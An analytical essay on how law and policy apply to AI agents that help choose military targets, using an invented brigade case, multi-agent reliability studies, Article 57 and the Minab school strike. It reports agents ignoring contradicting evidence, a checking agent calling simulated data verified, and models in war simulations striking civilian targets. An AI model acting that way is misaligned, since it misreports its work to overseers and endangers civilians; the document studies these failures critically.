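In the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" lets what is required vary with circumstances, as the American standard does. In 2025 the expert group's chair asked delegates whether people could exercise this control indirectly, before the system selects a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a Reaching Critical Will newsletter that follows the talks. If so, a commander could meet the standard by limiting where and when a weapon may operate.

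The phrase applies to weapons that identify, select and engage targets. The word "identify" has been removed from the draft and put back. Reaching Critical Will reports that the chair restored it in the December 2025 draft and added a subparagraph to address the concern that it would narrow the definition. The concern makes sense, since a weapon would have to perform more functions to qualify. A state could try to exploit this by having an agent at headquarters identify the targets and a drone engage them, then arguing that neither is an autonomous weapon. Other states could reply that the two form one system.

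The chair also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Türkiye later said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to human judgment and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. If the phrase only restates existing law, whatever judgment it requires is already required in any attack, including one that an agent helped to plan. If it creates a new duty, that duty applies only to systems that meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

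The July 2026 draft of the group's report was more detailed. According to ICRC (2026), it included four specific measures on human judgement and control in paragraph 36, a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and requirements of traceability and explainability. The traceability and explainability requirements would be useful for a language-model agent that drafts target lists, but they apply only to weapons.

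The November review conference did not turn this work into law. The expert group's two-year mandate is to "develop" an instrument. It avoids the word "negotiate", to which some delegations objected, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A News reports that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

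The summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023, and their documents cover more than weapons. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit concerns military uses of AI in general and calls for appropriate human involvement in developing, deploying and using them. It is not legally binding and does not specify which decisions in a targeting cycle a person must make.

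### Four agents under the rules

The table applies these texts to four kinds of agent. The planner drafts a campaign and divides missiles and aircraft among its parts. The analyst, which is the invented brigade's agent, nominates targets. The cyber agent looks for weaknesses in an enemy's network and can disable machines on it. The drone controller receives orders in plain language and directs armed drones.

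| Text | Campaign planner | Target-nominating analyst | Cyber agent | Controller of armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Outside, since it is not a weapon system | Outside as staff software. Inside if it forms part of a weapon, and then an operator must select the targets | Outside, by express exclusion | Inside. Needs senior review if the drones can select targets without a person |
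| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Must be reliable and controllable | Must be reliable and controllable | Must be reliable and controllable | Same, plus the directive's pending update |
| Joint targeting doctrine (April 2026, unreleased) | Relevant where the plan sets targeting priorities | Applies. Commander stays responsible, and staff must avoid over-reliance | Unclear from public accounts | Applies. Commander stays responsible |
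| Senate defence bill (not law) | Human judgment in planning attacks | Probably the same, since nominating targets is part of planning an attack | Depends on whether the operation counts as a military attack | Same, plus testing and reporting rules if fully autonomous |
| Convention draft (not law) | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Inside if the drones identify, select and engage without a person |
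| REAIM blueprint (not binding) | Appropriate human involvement | Appropriate human involvement | Appropriate human involvement | Appropriate human involvement |
| Pentagon AI principles (2020) | Appropriate judgment and care | Appropriate judgment and care | Appropriate judgment and care | Appropriate judgment and care |

The detailed rules apply mostly to the drone controller. The analyst most resembles the targeting software that US forces reportedly used against Iran, but the American texts now in force for it are either general or not public. Separate authorities govern military cyber operations, so the weapons rules do not cover the cyber agent, even though it may do direct harm by itself.

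A product's name is a poor guide to which column it belongs in. A planning tool that also sends coordinates to a launcher has moved towards the last column. If a staff connects its analysis agent to a drone controller and no person selects the targets, it may create an autonomous weapon without buying one. The column therefore has to be checked again whenever someone connects an agent to a new tool.

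### Whether the gaps matter

Officials who think the gaps matter little can point out that the law does not depend on the software. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that even autonomous weapons do not operate "in a legal vacuum", because humanitarian law already applies to them. It also applies to a strike that began with an agent's list, so planners and commanders still have to verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians. As the defence official told NOTUS, the person who operates an AI tool and that person's commanders must answer for using it lawfully.

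There is also a practical case for a narrow directive. If each of the more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil needed the approval of three senior officials, those officials would have no time left to review weapons. Most of these agents probably do low-risk work, such as looking up regulations.

The opposing argument is that general duties leave practical questions open. The law requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify what an agent's screen must show, how many errors are acceptable or who must watch for problems after a new model arrives. Directive 3000.09 settles some of these questions for weapons by requiring tests, understandable controls and monitoring. Just Security argues that in the war in Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after anyone fired a weapon, so a policy centred on the weapon can overlook autonomy in those steps.

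General AI policy could fill the gap, but evidence that the Pentagon follows it is mixed. The department adopted five ethical principles in 2020 and developed them into six tenets in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four officials reported that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment.

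The review covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The findings about the policy itself are more telling. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten positions by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

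The gap therefore seems most serious for the target-nominating analyst. People will usually rework a campaign plan many times before it leads to a strike, but an analyst's list may need only one more signature. The department could close much of this gap, without sending every staff tool to senior review, by extending the directive's duties on testing, controls and monitoring to any software that finds or ranks targets for a staff, wherever it runs. People would still argue over which software this covers, since a search engine can also help to find a target. But the directive already names the functions that matter, such as identifying possible targets and pointing them out to an operator, and the revision that Trump ordered would be an obvious place to apply them to software outside the weapon.

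## Finding the decisions an agent makes inside a larger task

Anyone who wants a person to exercise judgment over an agent's work has to know which judgments the work contains. In the invented brigade, the order to find and rank an artillery unit's supply vehicles and the officer's approval of the resulting list are easy to recognize as decisions, but most of what determines the list happens between them.

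### How to map a delegated task

A map of an agent's decisions starts from the order, the final product and a log of the steps between them. Most agent programs can log every tool call, result, stored note and message between agents. A logged step is a decision point if the agent could have done something else that would have changed the final product. For example, searching three days of drone footage instead of ten is a decision point if the shorter search misses a truck that delivers once a week. Searching the footage before the intercepts isn't one if the final product would be the same either way.

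For each decision point, the person drawing the map records what the agent chose, what else it could have chosen, what information it relied on and which later steps used the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides a grid that classifies every event in a run by its phase (setting the scope, planning, acting, reading results, checking, recovering, handing over, auditing) and by what it changes, such as the agent's own plan and knowledge or its messages to other agents. The grid helps reveal choices that are easy to miss. For example, an agent may limit its search to trucks while setting the scope, and later steps may never reconsider that limit.

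The links between steps need recording too. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system that records, with each output, which earlier outputs it depends on. If a staff kept such a record and later found that an intercept was false, it could look up every vehicle whose place on the list depended on that intercept.

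Davidovic points out that the language model in these systems decides when to seek human input, and that even when engineers have written explicit rules for this, the model interprets them. A log does not show questions the agent never asked, so the map needs an entry for each point where the agent could have consulted the staff but carried on instead.

One run may not be enough to map an agent's decisions. When Mazhar and colleagues ran the same 20 tasks five times each on clean data, the agents followed nearly identical sequences of steps, though the researchers had fixed the agents' roles and reduced randomness in the model's output as far as the settings allowed. They then corrupted the input, for instance by swapping table columns or blurring an image. In about 80% of the runs that departed from the clean version, the agents switched to another strategy. A map made from an exercise with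 tidy data may therefore miss choices an agent makes with the poor data of a real operation.

### Thirty choices and twelve approvals

The following run is entirely invented. The main agent divides the brigade's order among six sub-agents that work one after another. The first collects sightings, the second weighs the sources, the third identifies individual vehicles, the fourth looks for patterns in their movements, the fifth ranks the vehicles and the sixth drafts the list. Each makes five choices, which the table sorts by what they determine.

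| Sub-agent (invented) | What "supplying" means | Which report to trust | When the evidence is enough | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Looks for trucks only, not vans or tractors | Searches footage, intercepts and informants' reports, but not patrol logs | Stops after one search, despite a gap in the second night's footage | Searches 15 km around the guns; covers three days |
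| Source weighing | None | Prefers footage to an intercept that gives another arrival time; treats two similar intercepts as independent; gives older reports less weight; puts informants last | Accepts a single source if it is a camera | None |
| Identification | Takes any covered truck for a cargo carrier; sets "near the guns" at 500 metres | Prefers a clear image to a later, blurred one | Accepts a match at 70% confidence | Treats similar trucks on different nights as one truck |
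| Pattern analysis | Counts food and fuel as supplies; requires a stop at night | None | Takes visits on two nights as a pattern; makes one query for an innocent explanation | Assumes that trucks kept to their routine during the gap in the footage |
| Ranking | Measures a truck's importance by the weight of its load | None | Cuts the list at twelve | Leaves out doubts about identity; leaves out nearby houses; favours trucks that are easy to find |
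| Drafting | Calls all twelve "ammunition supply vehicles" | Cites the footage without the conflicting intercept | Drops the word "probably" | Omits the discarded trucks; shows one image per vehicle |

Seven of the thirty choices define "supplying". The order did not specify whether a truck that brings bread counts, or how close to the guns a truck must stop to count. An officer could have answered such questions quickly, but nobody asked. Another seven choices determine which report to trust, and seven more determine when the evidence is enough. The remaining nine include the choices of search area, the order of the list and how much of the evidence the officer sees.

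Suppose a covered truck collects milk churns before dawn from a farm 400 metres from the guns. The footage shows it there on the first and third nights. An informant has reported that a dairy uses the road, but informant reports come last. The agent searches only once for an innocent explanation, by looking for shops on a map, and finds nothing because the map does not mark the farm as a dairy. The truck ranks seventh because full churns make it heavy, and the officer reads that it is an ammunition supply vehicle.

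A careful analyst might have made several of these choices, and none is absurd. The problem is that no sub-agent had to decide whether this truck carries shells to those guns. That judgment was broken into parts so small that each looks like routine data handling.

Approving the twelve vehicles does not let the officer review the decision as a whole. Each approval covers one vehicle, and nothing in the dairy truck's entry suggests rejecting it. The officer can remove vehicles from the draft but cannot restore any of the 388 discarded trucks, because the draft leaves them out. Most of the thirty choices are rules, such as the 500-metre limit, that apply to every truck the sub-agents consider, so removing one vehicle leaves those rules in force for the other eleven.

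### Whether later steps catch earlier mistakes

Fragmentation would matter less if later sub-agents corrected the errors of earlier ones. Most experiments on such correction used question-answering tasks, and none involved targeting. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to each failure. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run, often as a wrong assumption in a plan or a list of supposed facts. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs, and in 19 others an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One checking agent, for example, noted that the distances in a question about gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in 31%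 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error.

The figures come only from failed runs, so they do not show how often agents recover. Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and no human checked it. Its choice of the original error was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the runs that had one. That is reasonable agreement, since the human annotators were looking for the decisive mistake rather than the earliest.

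Mazhar and colleagues measured recovery by comparing 614 pairs of runs, one with clean input and one with corrupted input, on tasks that required agents to read documents, tables, images or recordings. In 40.3% of the pairs, the corrupted run took a different route and still reached the right answer. In 15.3%, it followed much the same steps as the clean run and got the answer wrong. The runs that recovered typically used one and a half times as much text as the clean ones, while the runs that failed in this way used about the same amount. A supervisor who watches for unusual activity would therefore notice many of the runs that are recovering and miss the ones that need stopping.

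The effect of an error also depends on where it enters the system. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in systems built on three open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried six ways of linking the agents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the error as part of a shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In the brigade, a wrong position for the guns in the original order would be a shared error. A mistake by the collection sub-agent probably falls between the two, because it starts in one place but all the later sub-agents work from its results.

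Adding a check helps, though it is hard to tell by how much. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Google, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures and measured how much errors grew during a run, relative to a single agent. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and 4.4-fold when a coordinating agent checked them. But this measure did not significantly predict performance after controlling for other features of the teams, so the gap between the two figures does not show an equally large gap in reliability. The task made more difference. Teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial research, which splits into independent parts, and up to 70% worse on planning a sequence of dependent steps. The brigade's task has both kinds of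 work, since several agents could search for trucks at once but nobody can rank trucks before identifying them.

Information about uncertainty also tends to get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the form of the hand-off. An agent may identify a truck after a clear match or after a near tie between two possibilities, but it passes on the same words either way. The ranking sub-agent receives "truck 7" and cannot tell that the match barely reached 70%. In the paper's tests, every receiving model was less overconfident when it was also given a signal of uncertainty.

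Asking the last agent how sure it is would not solve the problem. *Lost in Communication*, a study of one agent relaying another's reply, found only a weak relationship between the two agents' uncertainty, even when the content of the message stayed the same. The drafting sub-agent could therefore show high confidence in a list that rests on a doubtful identification.

A text passed between agents can lose detail and still seem more credible to readers. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story through a chain of 100 language-model agents, each of which had to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 marked details survived. Names and the main sum of money tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Readers rated the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered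 fewer facts. The loss could be much smaller in the brigade's chain, which has only six hand-offs, and the agents in the study were prompted to condense. But most of the loss happened in the first 20 hand-offs.

### The argument that human judgment drops out

Davidovic goes further and argues that, because of how agents work, using them in some parts of the kill chain leaves human judgment with no real effect, even if people remain present and sign every approval.

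Her argument begins with four features that make these agents useful. They take initiative, for instance by tasking a second sensor when the first is unclear. They interpret material that no one has put into a standard format, such as a patrol's notes. They are goal-directed, turning a commander's aim into smaller goals and reordering these as circumstances change. They also have a dynamic memory of past observations. Together, these features let a commander say mid-operation that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask the agent which one. In older systems, engineers would have had to anticipate that goal.

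She argues that the same features move authority away from people. By authority she means both the power to make morally and legally important choices and the responsibility for forming the beliefs behind them. Initiative lets the agent decide when it has enough evidence and when to consult anyone. Interpretation lets it decide what a report or a rule means, by a process that people cannot easily inspect. When it divides up a goal, it restates what the commander wanted. Memory can make it respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who then cannot tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

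She then proposes that any standard of human judgment must at least require a person's judgment to be a key part of the ordinary explanation of why something happened, and of its justification. How someone combined and analysed the data explains much of why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent did that work, people's judgment does not play the required part. She concludes that using agents this way is incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the UN expert group's draft. Her conclusion covers only some agents, mainly those that fuse data or manage battles where lives are at stake.

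The weakest step in Davidovic's argument is the inference that if an agent makes choices, human judgment has no effect. An agent can displace a person's judgment to different degrees, but Davidovic treats the inference as almost true by definition, because she takes displacing judgment to mean making it insignificant to the outcome. If the brigade's officer had written in the order that only ammunition counts and that every vehicle needs two independent sources, the officer's judgment would help to explain the list, even though the sub-agents did the rest. Davidovic's argument is more convincing for a system that continuously merges thousands of sensor feeds, where nobody could write down the important choices in advance.

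She considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgment when they develop and test the agent, and that diplomats already accept that some control takes place before deployment. She agrees that people need not decide at every step, but replies that their decisions can be too far removed from the agent's actions. Once an agent reworks its goals and draws on its own memory, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's explain what it did. This seems right about the dairy truck, since testers may have measured how often the software misidentifies trucks but could not have considered that farm.

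Another objection is that people can supervise the agent while it works. She takes this seriously because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. She replies that the work is too fast, variable and voluminous for anyone to follow, so another agent would have to do the watching and would make interpretations of its own. The people above it would be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether a target was the right one. This reply depends on the scale of the work, and it may well hold for battlefield data fusion, but a trained officer could read thirty logged choices if someone had extracted them from the log.

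The most practically important objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would attribute the error to what the officer left out, not to the prosecutor's signature. The informant's report about the dairy corresponds to the video, and the brigade officer to the prosecutor. The analogy also suggests a milder remedy than the one she considers first, because a duty to hand over the whole file could protect the next defendant without removing the police from the case.

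That first remedy is a ban on language-model agents for data fusion and battle management. She rejects it as unrealistic because such agents are already in use in some forms and are, in her view, here to stay. Her objection is a political prediction, and she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. Her evidence is also thin, since she acknowledges that there is no public sign that a language-model agent is central to Anduril's Lattice, her main example. States may find it easier to ban a practice before they depend on it, but the Pentagon's January strategy shows that it has little interest in doing so.

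She recommends instead changing what people expect of human judgment. Governments should stop treating it as the central safeguard where it cannot work, because nominal approval is then "window dressing" that draws attention away from better protections. They should develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and require stronger oversight, with some parts of the controlling program that no language model interprets. Where they do keep human judgment, they should limit how far that judgment may be from the outcome, depending on what it is meant to achieve.

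The idea of parts that no model interprets is the easiest to apply to the brigade. A few lines of ordinary code could stop any vehicle with only one source from reaching the ranking sub-agent. Whoever wrote that rule, rather than the model, would then make one of the seven choices about sufficient evidence.

### Human staffs divide and filter too

A brigade staff without any software would face most of the same thirty choices. The staff would have to decide how far from the guns to search, which intercept to believe and when to stop looking. The commander would see a short list and rarely hear about the vehicles that junior analysts had dropped. Ghafouri and Ferrara cite decades of research which found that people simplify a story as they retell it and leave out doubts and sources. If approving an agent's list means little because others chose the evidence, it is hard to see why approving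 a human staff's list means more.

Davidovic's analogy suggests an answer. When the police officer leaves out the alibi, a person's judgment still explains the wrongful charge, even if it isn't the prosecutor's. When a staff produces a bad list, an investigator can usually trace it to particular people's choices. With an agent, the investigator may be able to trace it only to a model's output. The comparison with staffs therefore weakens the complaint that a commander sees only a filtered list, but not the complaint that no person did the filtering.

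An agent also works faster than a staff. A staff may take a day over such a list, and in that time new footage arrives or an officer at the next desk mentions the dairy. An agent may finish before anything like that happens. But a staff could also use the speed to check the work, by rerunning the task with a narrower meaning of "supplying" and seeing which vehicles disappear from the list.

Officers who trained together can share mistaken assumptions, and sub-agents that run on one model probably share more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes this weakness, which was noted earlier for Thunderforge. Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that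 their errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, which could distort the result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on what they are compared with. Most models get hard questions wrong, so two models can fail together without having anything else in common. The same is true of two analysts looking at a blurred image. Whether shared errors come from similar models or hard questions, a second model's agreement that truck 7 carries ammunition would be weaker evidence than it seems. These studies do not establish how much better a second analyst would be.

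An agent's work is easier to record than a person's, because people settle a great deal in conversation and write down little of it, while a program can store every search and message. After a strike on the dairy truck, an investigator with a full log could find the step at which the agent discounted the informant's report. The log would not show how close the model had come to a different choice unless engineers had set it up to record that too.

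Questioning works better on people than on agents. An officer can ask an analyst why she discounted the informant, and she may give a reason, admit that she never read the report, or remember the dairy the next time. An agent will also answer, but the model composes its answer when asked, from whatever text it still has, and the answer may not match what led to the choice. The last agent in a chain also cannot restore details that never reached it. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had a final agent rewrite the relayed story for a human reader, the average number of surviving details went from 8.7 to 8.8. The brigade's officer would have to search the log for the informant's report, and would first need a reason to suspect that it existed.

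An analyst can also raise a doubt without being asked. An agent's output sometimes includes doubts too, but the rest of the system has to respond to them. In 14 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent's output expressed uncertainty, for example by requesting verification, and no other agent acted on it.

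## Meeting the law of targeting when agents do the analysis

The legal duty to make a judgment stays with people even when a staff divides that judgment among sub-agents. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the invented brigade, those people are the officer who approves the twelve vehicles, the planners who use the list and the commander who orders the strike. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The core of Article 57 still binds American forces as customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, though governments disagree about some details.

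### What Article 57 requires

An attacker must verify that a target is a military objective, as defined in Article 52. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck that carries shells to the guns qualifies through its use, but it may no longer qualify a week later if it is hauling gravel. If there is doubt about whether something normally civilian, such as a house or a school, is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

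"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian factors. A crew under fire may therefore check less than a staff with a day to spare. In the invented example, the trucks came back night after night, so the staff had time to ask for a daylight image of the seventh truck or to read the report the force already had from an informant about the dairy. The officer cannot use the label "ammunition supply vehicle" as verification, because it is the conclusion that needs verifying.

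Software can do much of the analysis needed to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, for instance by comparing how far fragments from different munitions travel. But in the hypothetical case, the ranking sub-agent left out the nearby houses, so the officer sees nothing on screen that would prompt using a smaller munition or waiting until the truck reaches an open road. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger. The agent ranked the trucks by load and favoured those that were easy to find, because its instructions did not include danger to civilians as a criterion.

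A casualty estimate cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol accepts that commanders have a fairly broad margin of judgment on this question and says that common sense and good faith should guide them.

Finally, a force must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This wording was easy to apply when people were the first to see new evidence. Suppose new footage of the milk churns reaches the agent an hour after the officer approves the list, and the agent stores it without alerting anyone. It is doubtful that anything has become apparent to the force. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and it is hard to say that a staff takes such care if it sets up its software so that contrary evidence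 reaches nobody. An agent could be especially useful here because it can watch the footage until the last moment, which a tired analyst may not manage. The crew would need a way to receive the agent's warning and enough time to act on it.

### Facts and evaluations

The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian and human rights law, published a report in March 2024 on expert consultations about AI in decisions on the use of force. That August, Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl discussed the subject on the ICRC's blog. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) summarizes their view that software can help identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate damage. Where the law requires a decision, such as whether someone is a lawful target, software can in their view inform human judgment but should never replace it.

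Asking whether more evidence could settle a question helps separate questions of fact from evaluations. Where the truck stood at three in the morning is a question of fact, and a better photograph might answer it. No photograph can settle whether a driver who brings bread to gunners contributes effectively to military action, or whether two sightings are enough to act on, because these are evaluations.

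An agent's output often mixes facts with legal evaluations. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets, because each raises its own problems. If an agent translates an intercepted message, a linguist can check the translation against the recording. An agent that nominates a truck as a target has already applied some definition of a military objective, even if nobody wrote one down. An officer who treats that nomination as a fact has let the software make the legal evaluation.

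Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, worries most about legal judgments being turned into thresholds and statistics, a long trend that she sees AI tools continuing with more speed and scale. For example, US commanders used to work with a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed higher-level approval. The cutoff determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. But if the cutoff is ten, a strike expected to kill eight civilians can easily seem acceptable before anyone has asked what it would achieve.

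She also disputes the idea that decision support is harmless because a person will catch its errors. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), she and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague observe that the legal debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid comparatively little attention to decision support. They have also argued that forces have come to rely on proportionality at the expense of precautions, which should come first. An officer in the invented brigade would make this mistake by asking how many people a strike on the farm might kill before asking what the truck carries.

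*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), by Anna Nadibaidze, Ingvild Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, reviews reported uses by the United States, Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and focuses on how people and software work together. It treats that interaction, and the trust people place in the software, as risks of their own. A tool can be accurate and still lead to unlawful attacks if its users stop looking for what it misses. The review also discusses possible humanitarian benefits.

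Some writers put those benefits first. Dorsey cites Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, who wrote in 2022 about using AI to reduce civilian harm, and a 2023 article by H. W. Meerveld and colleagues, *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military*. Article 57 gives this view strong support. If software can search ten days of footage for children in a few minutes, the search has become feasible, and a commander who skips it may be breaking the law. This argument justifies software that looks for reasons not to strike much better than software that produces more targets, because the law contains no duty to find targets.

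None of this scholarship depends on rewriting Article 57, so the claim that existing law is sufficient is less controversial than it may appear. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, finds that United States, United Kingdom and NATO policies use different phrases for human involvement but rest on the same legal rules. It criticizes Australia for not publishing a procedure for applying those rules to AI recommendations. Scholars disagree more sharply about whether commanders can still do what the law requires once software shapes what they see.

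### What language models chose in simulated wars

There is little direct evidence on how language models apply these rules. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 play nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions over several turns. Drinkall counted how often the models targeted civilian objects, which breaches the duty of distinction, and assigned each strike a simulated number of civilian casualties.

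In Drinkall's simulations, all three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average casualty value of the strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall concludes that a force choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

He calls the work a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The models are also old, and they decided on strikes for a fictional country, whereas an agent on a staff would sort evidence for an officer. The exact rates are therefore of little use to a commander today. The rise in the casualty figures over the turns is more concerning, because an agent on a long task also builds on its own earlier output. Testing such an agent with single questions would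 probably miss a similar drift.

### A commander with ninety seconds

The law judges commanders by what was reasonable at the time. Ian Henderson and Kate Reece describe the "reasonable military commander" test as objective but qualified. It compares the commander's decision with what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, with the same experience and the information reasonably available. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

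The Cove's article applies the test to an imagined strike decision under severe time pressure. At 2:47 in the morning, an ally's software recommends that a commander strike one of seven targets on a list. Intelligence officers whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, puts one question to the ally's intelligence staff and approves the strike. It goes well, but the commander thinks about it for six months.

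It can be reasonable to rely on something one cannot check. Commanders have always acted on reports from forward observers whom they could not question for long, because they knew how observers train, how often they make mistakes and what happens to those who lie. Similarly, a commander could reasonably rely on software tested against similar targets in similar terrain if the staff knew its error rate and where it performed badly.

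A score of 0.94 may express only how closely an image matches a type of vehicle, which leaves open who is driving and whether a family lives next door. Even if the score were an accurate probability that the software had identified a target correctly, and seven targets each had that score with independent errors, the chance that at least one identification was wrong would be about 35%.

Reports about Israel's Lavender system raised the same issue at a much larger scale. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff approved the system's proposed targets after about twenty seconds each. The Israeli military called the magazine's figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. If the twenty-second figure is accurate, it is hard to see how the targets were verified, unless colleagues had already checked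 them against other sources.

Much depends on why the commander has only ninety seconds. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, very little checking is feasible, and a reasonable commander may act on thin evidence. If the deadline comes from the staff's own tempo, the commander can wait. Article 57 restricts attacks but never requires one, so declining to strike is always lawful under it, though holding fire may leave the commander's own troops in danger. The Cove ends by reminding readers that they "can say no".

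Most of the checking in that scenario belongs in the sixteen hours before the recommendation arrives. The author proposes five questions for the legal officer. The first, and most useful, is whether the target is lawful based on the verification the force holds "independent of the AI". For the dairy truck, the answer would be no, because every item supporting the label came through the agent. The legal officer could ask this question without knowing how the agent works.

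### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, relying on unnamed officials who worked on the investigation.

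The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017, builders appear to have finished the walls and entrances that separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and became a recommended target for the first day.

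Officials told the newspaper that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected the software to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in that field reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

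A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials blamed an old classification of the building. In both accounts, the legal failure is that nobody confirmed that the building was a military objective. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence.

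The evidence about AI's role is weaker. The officials listed overreliance on Maven among several causes, but the investigation that would support this is not public. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. No public evidence shows that a language model or an agent handled the site. According to the available accounts, people supplied a false record and software passed it on.

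The case is therefore poor evidence about agents, but it helps clarify what "feasible" means. The satellite images were commercially available and the analyst's note already existed, so it is hard to argue that nobody could have checked. The Pentagon could reply that it had to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and military considerations count towards feasibility. But surprise depended on striking quickly across the country, and removing one unverified building from the list would hardly have endangered it.

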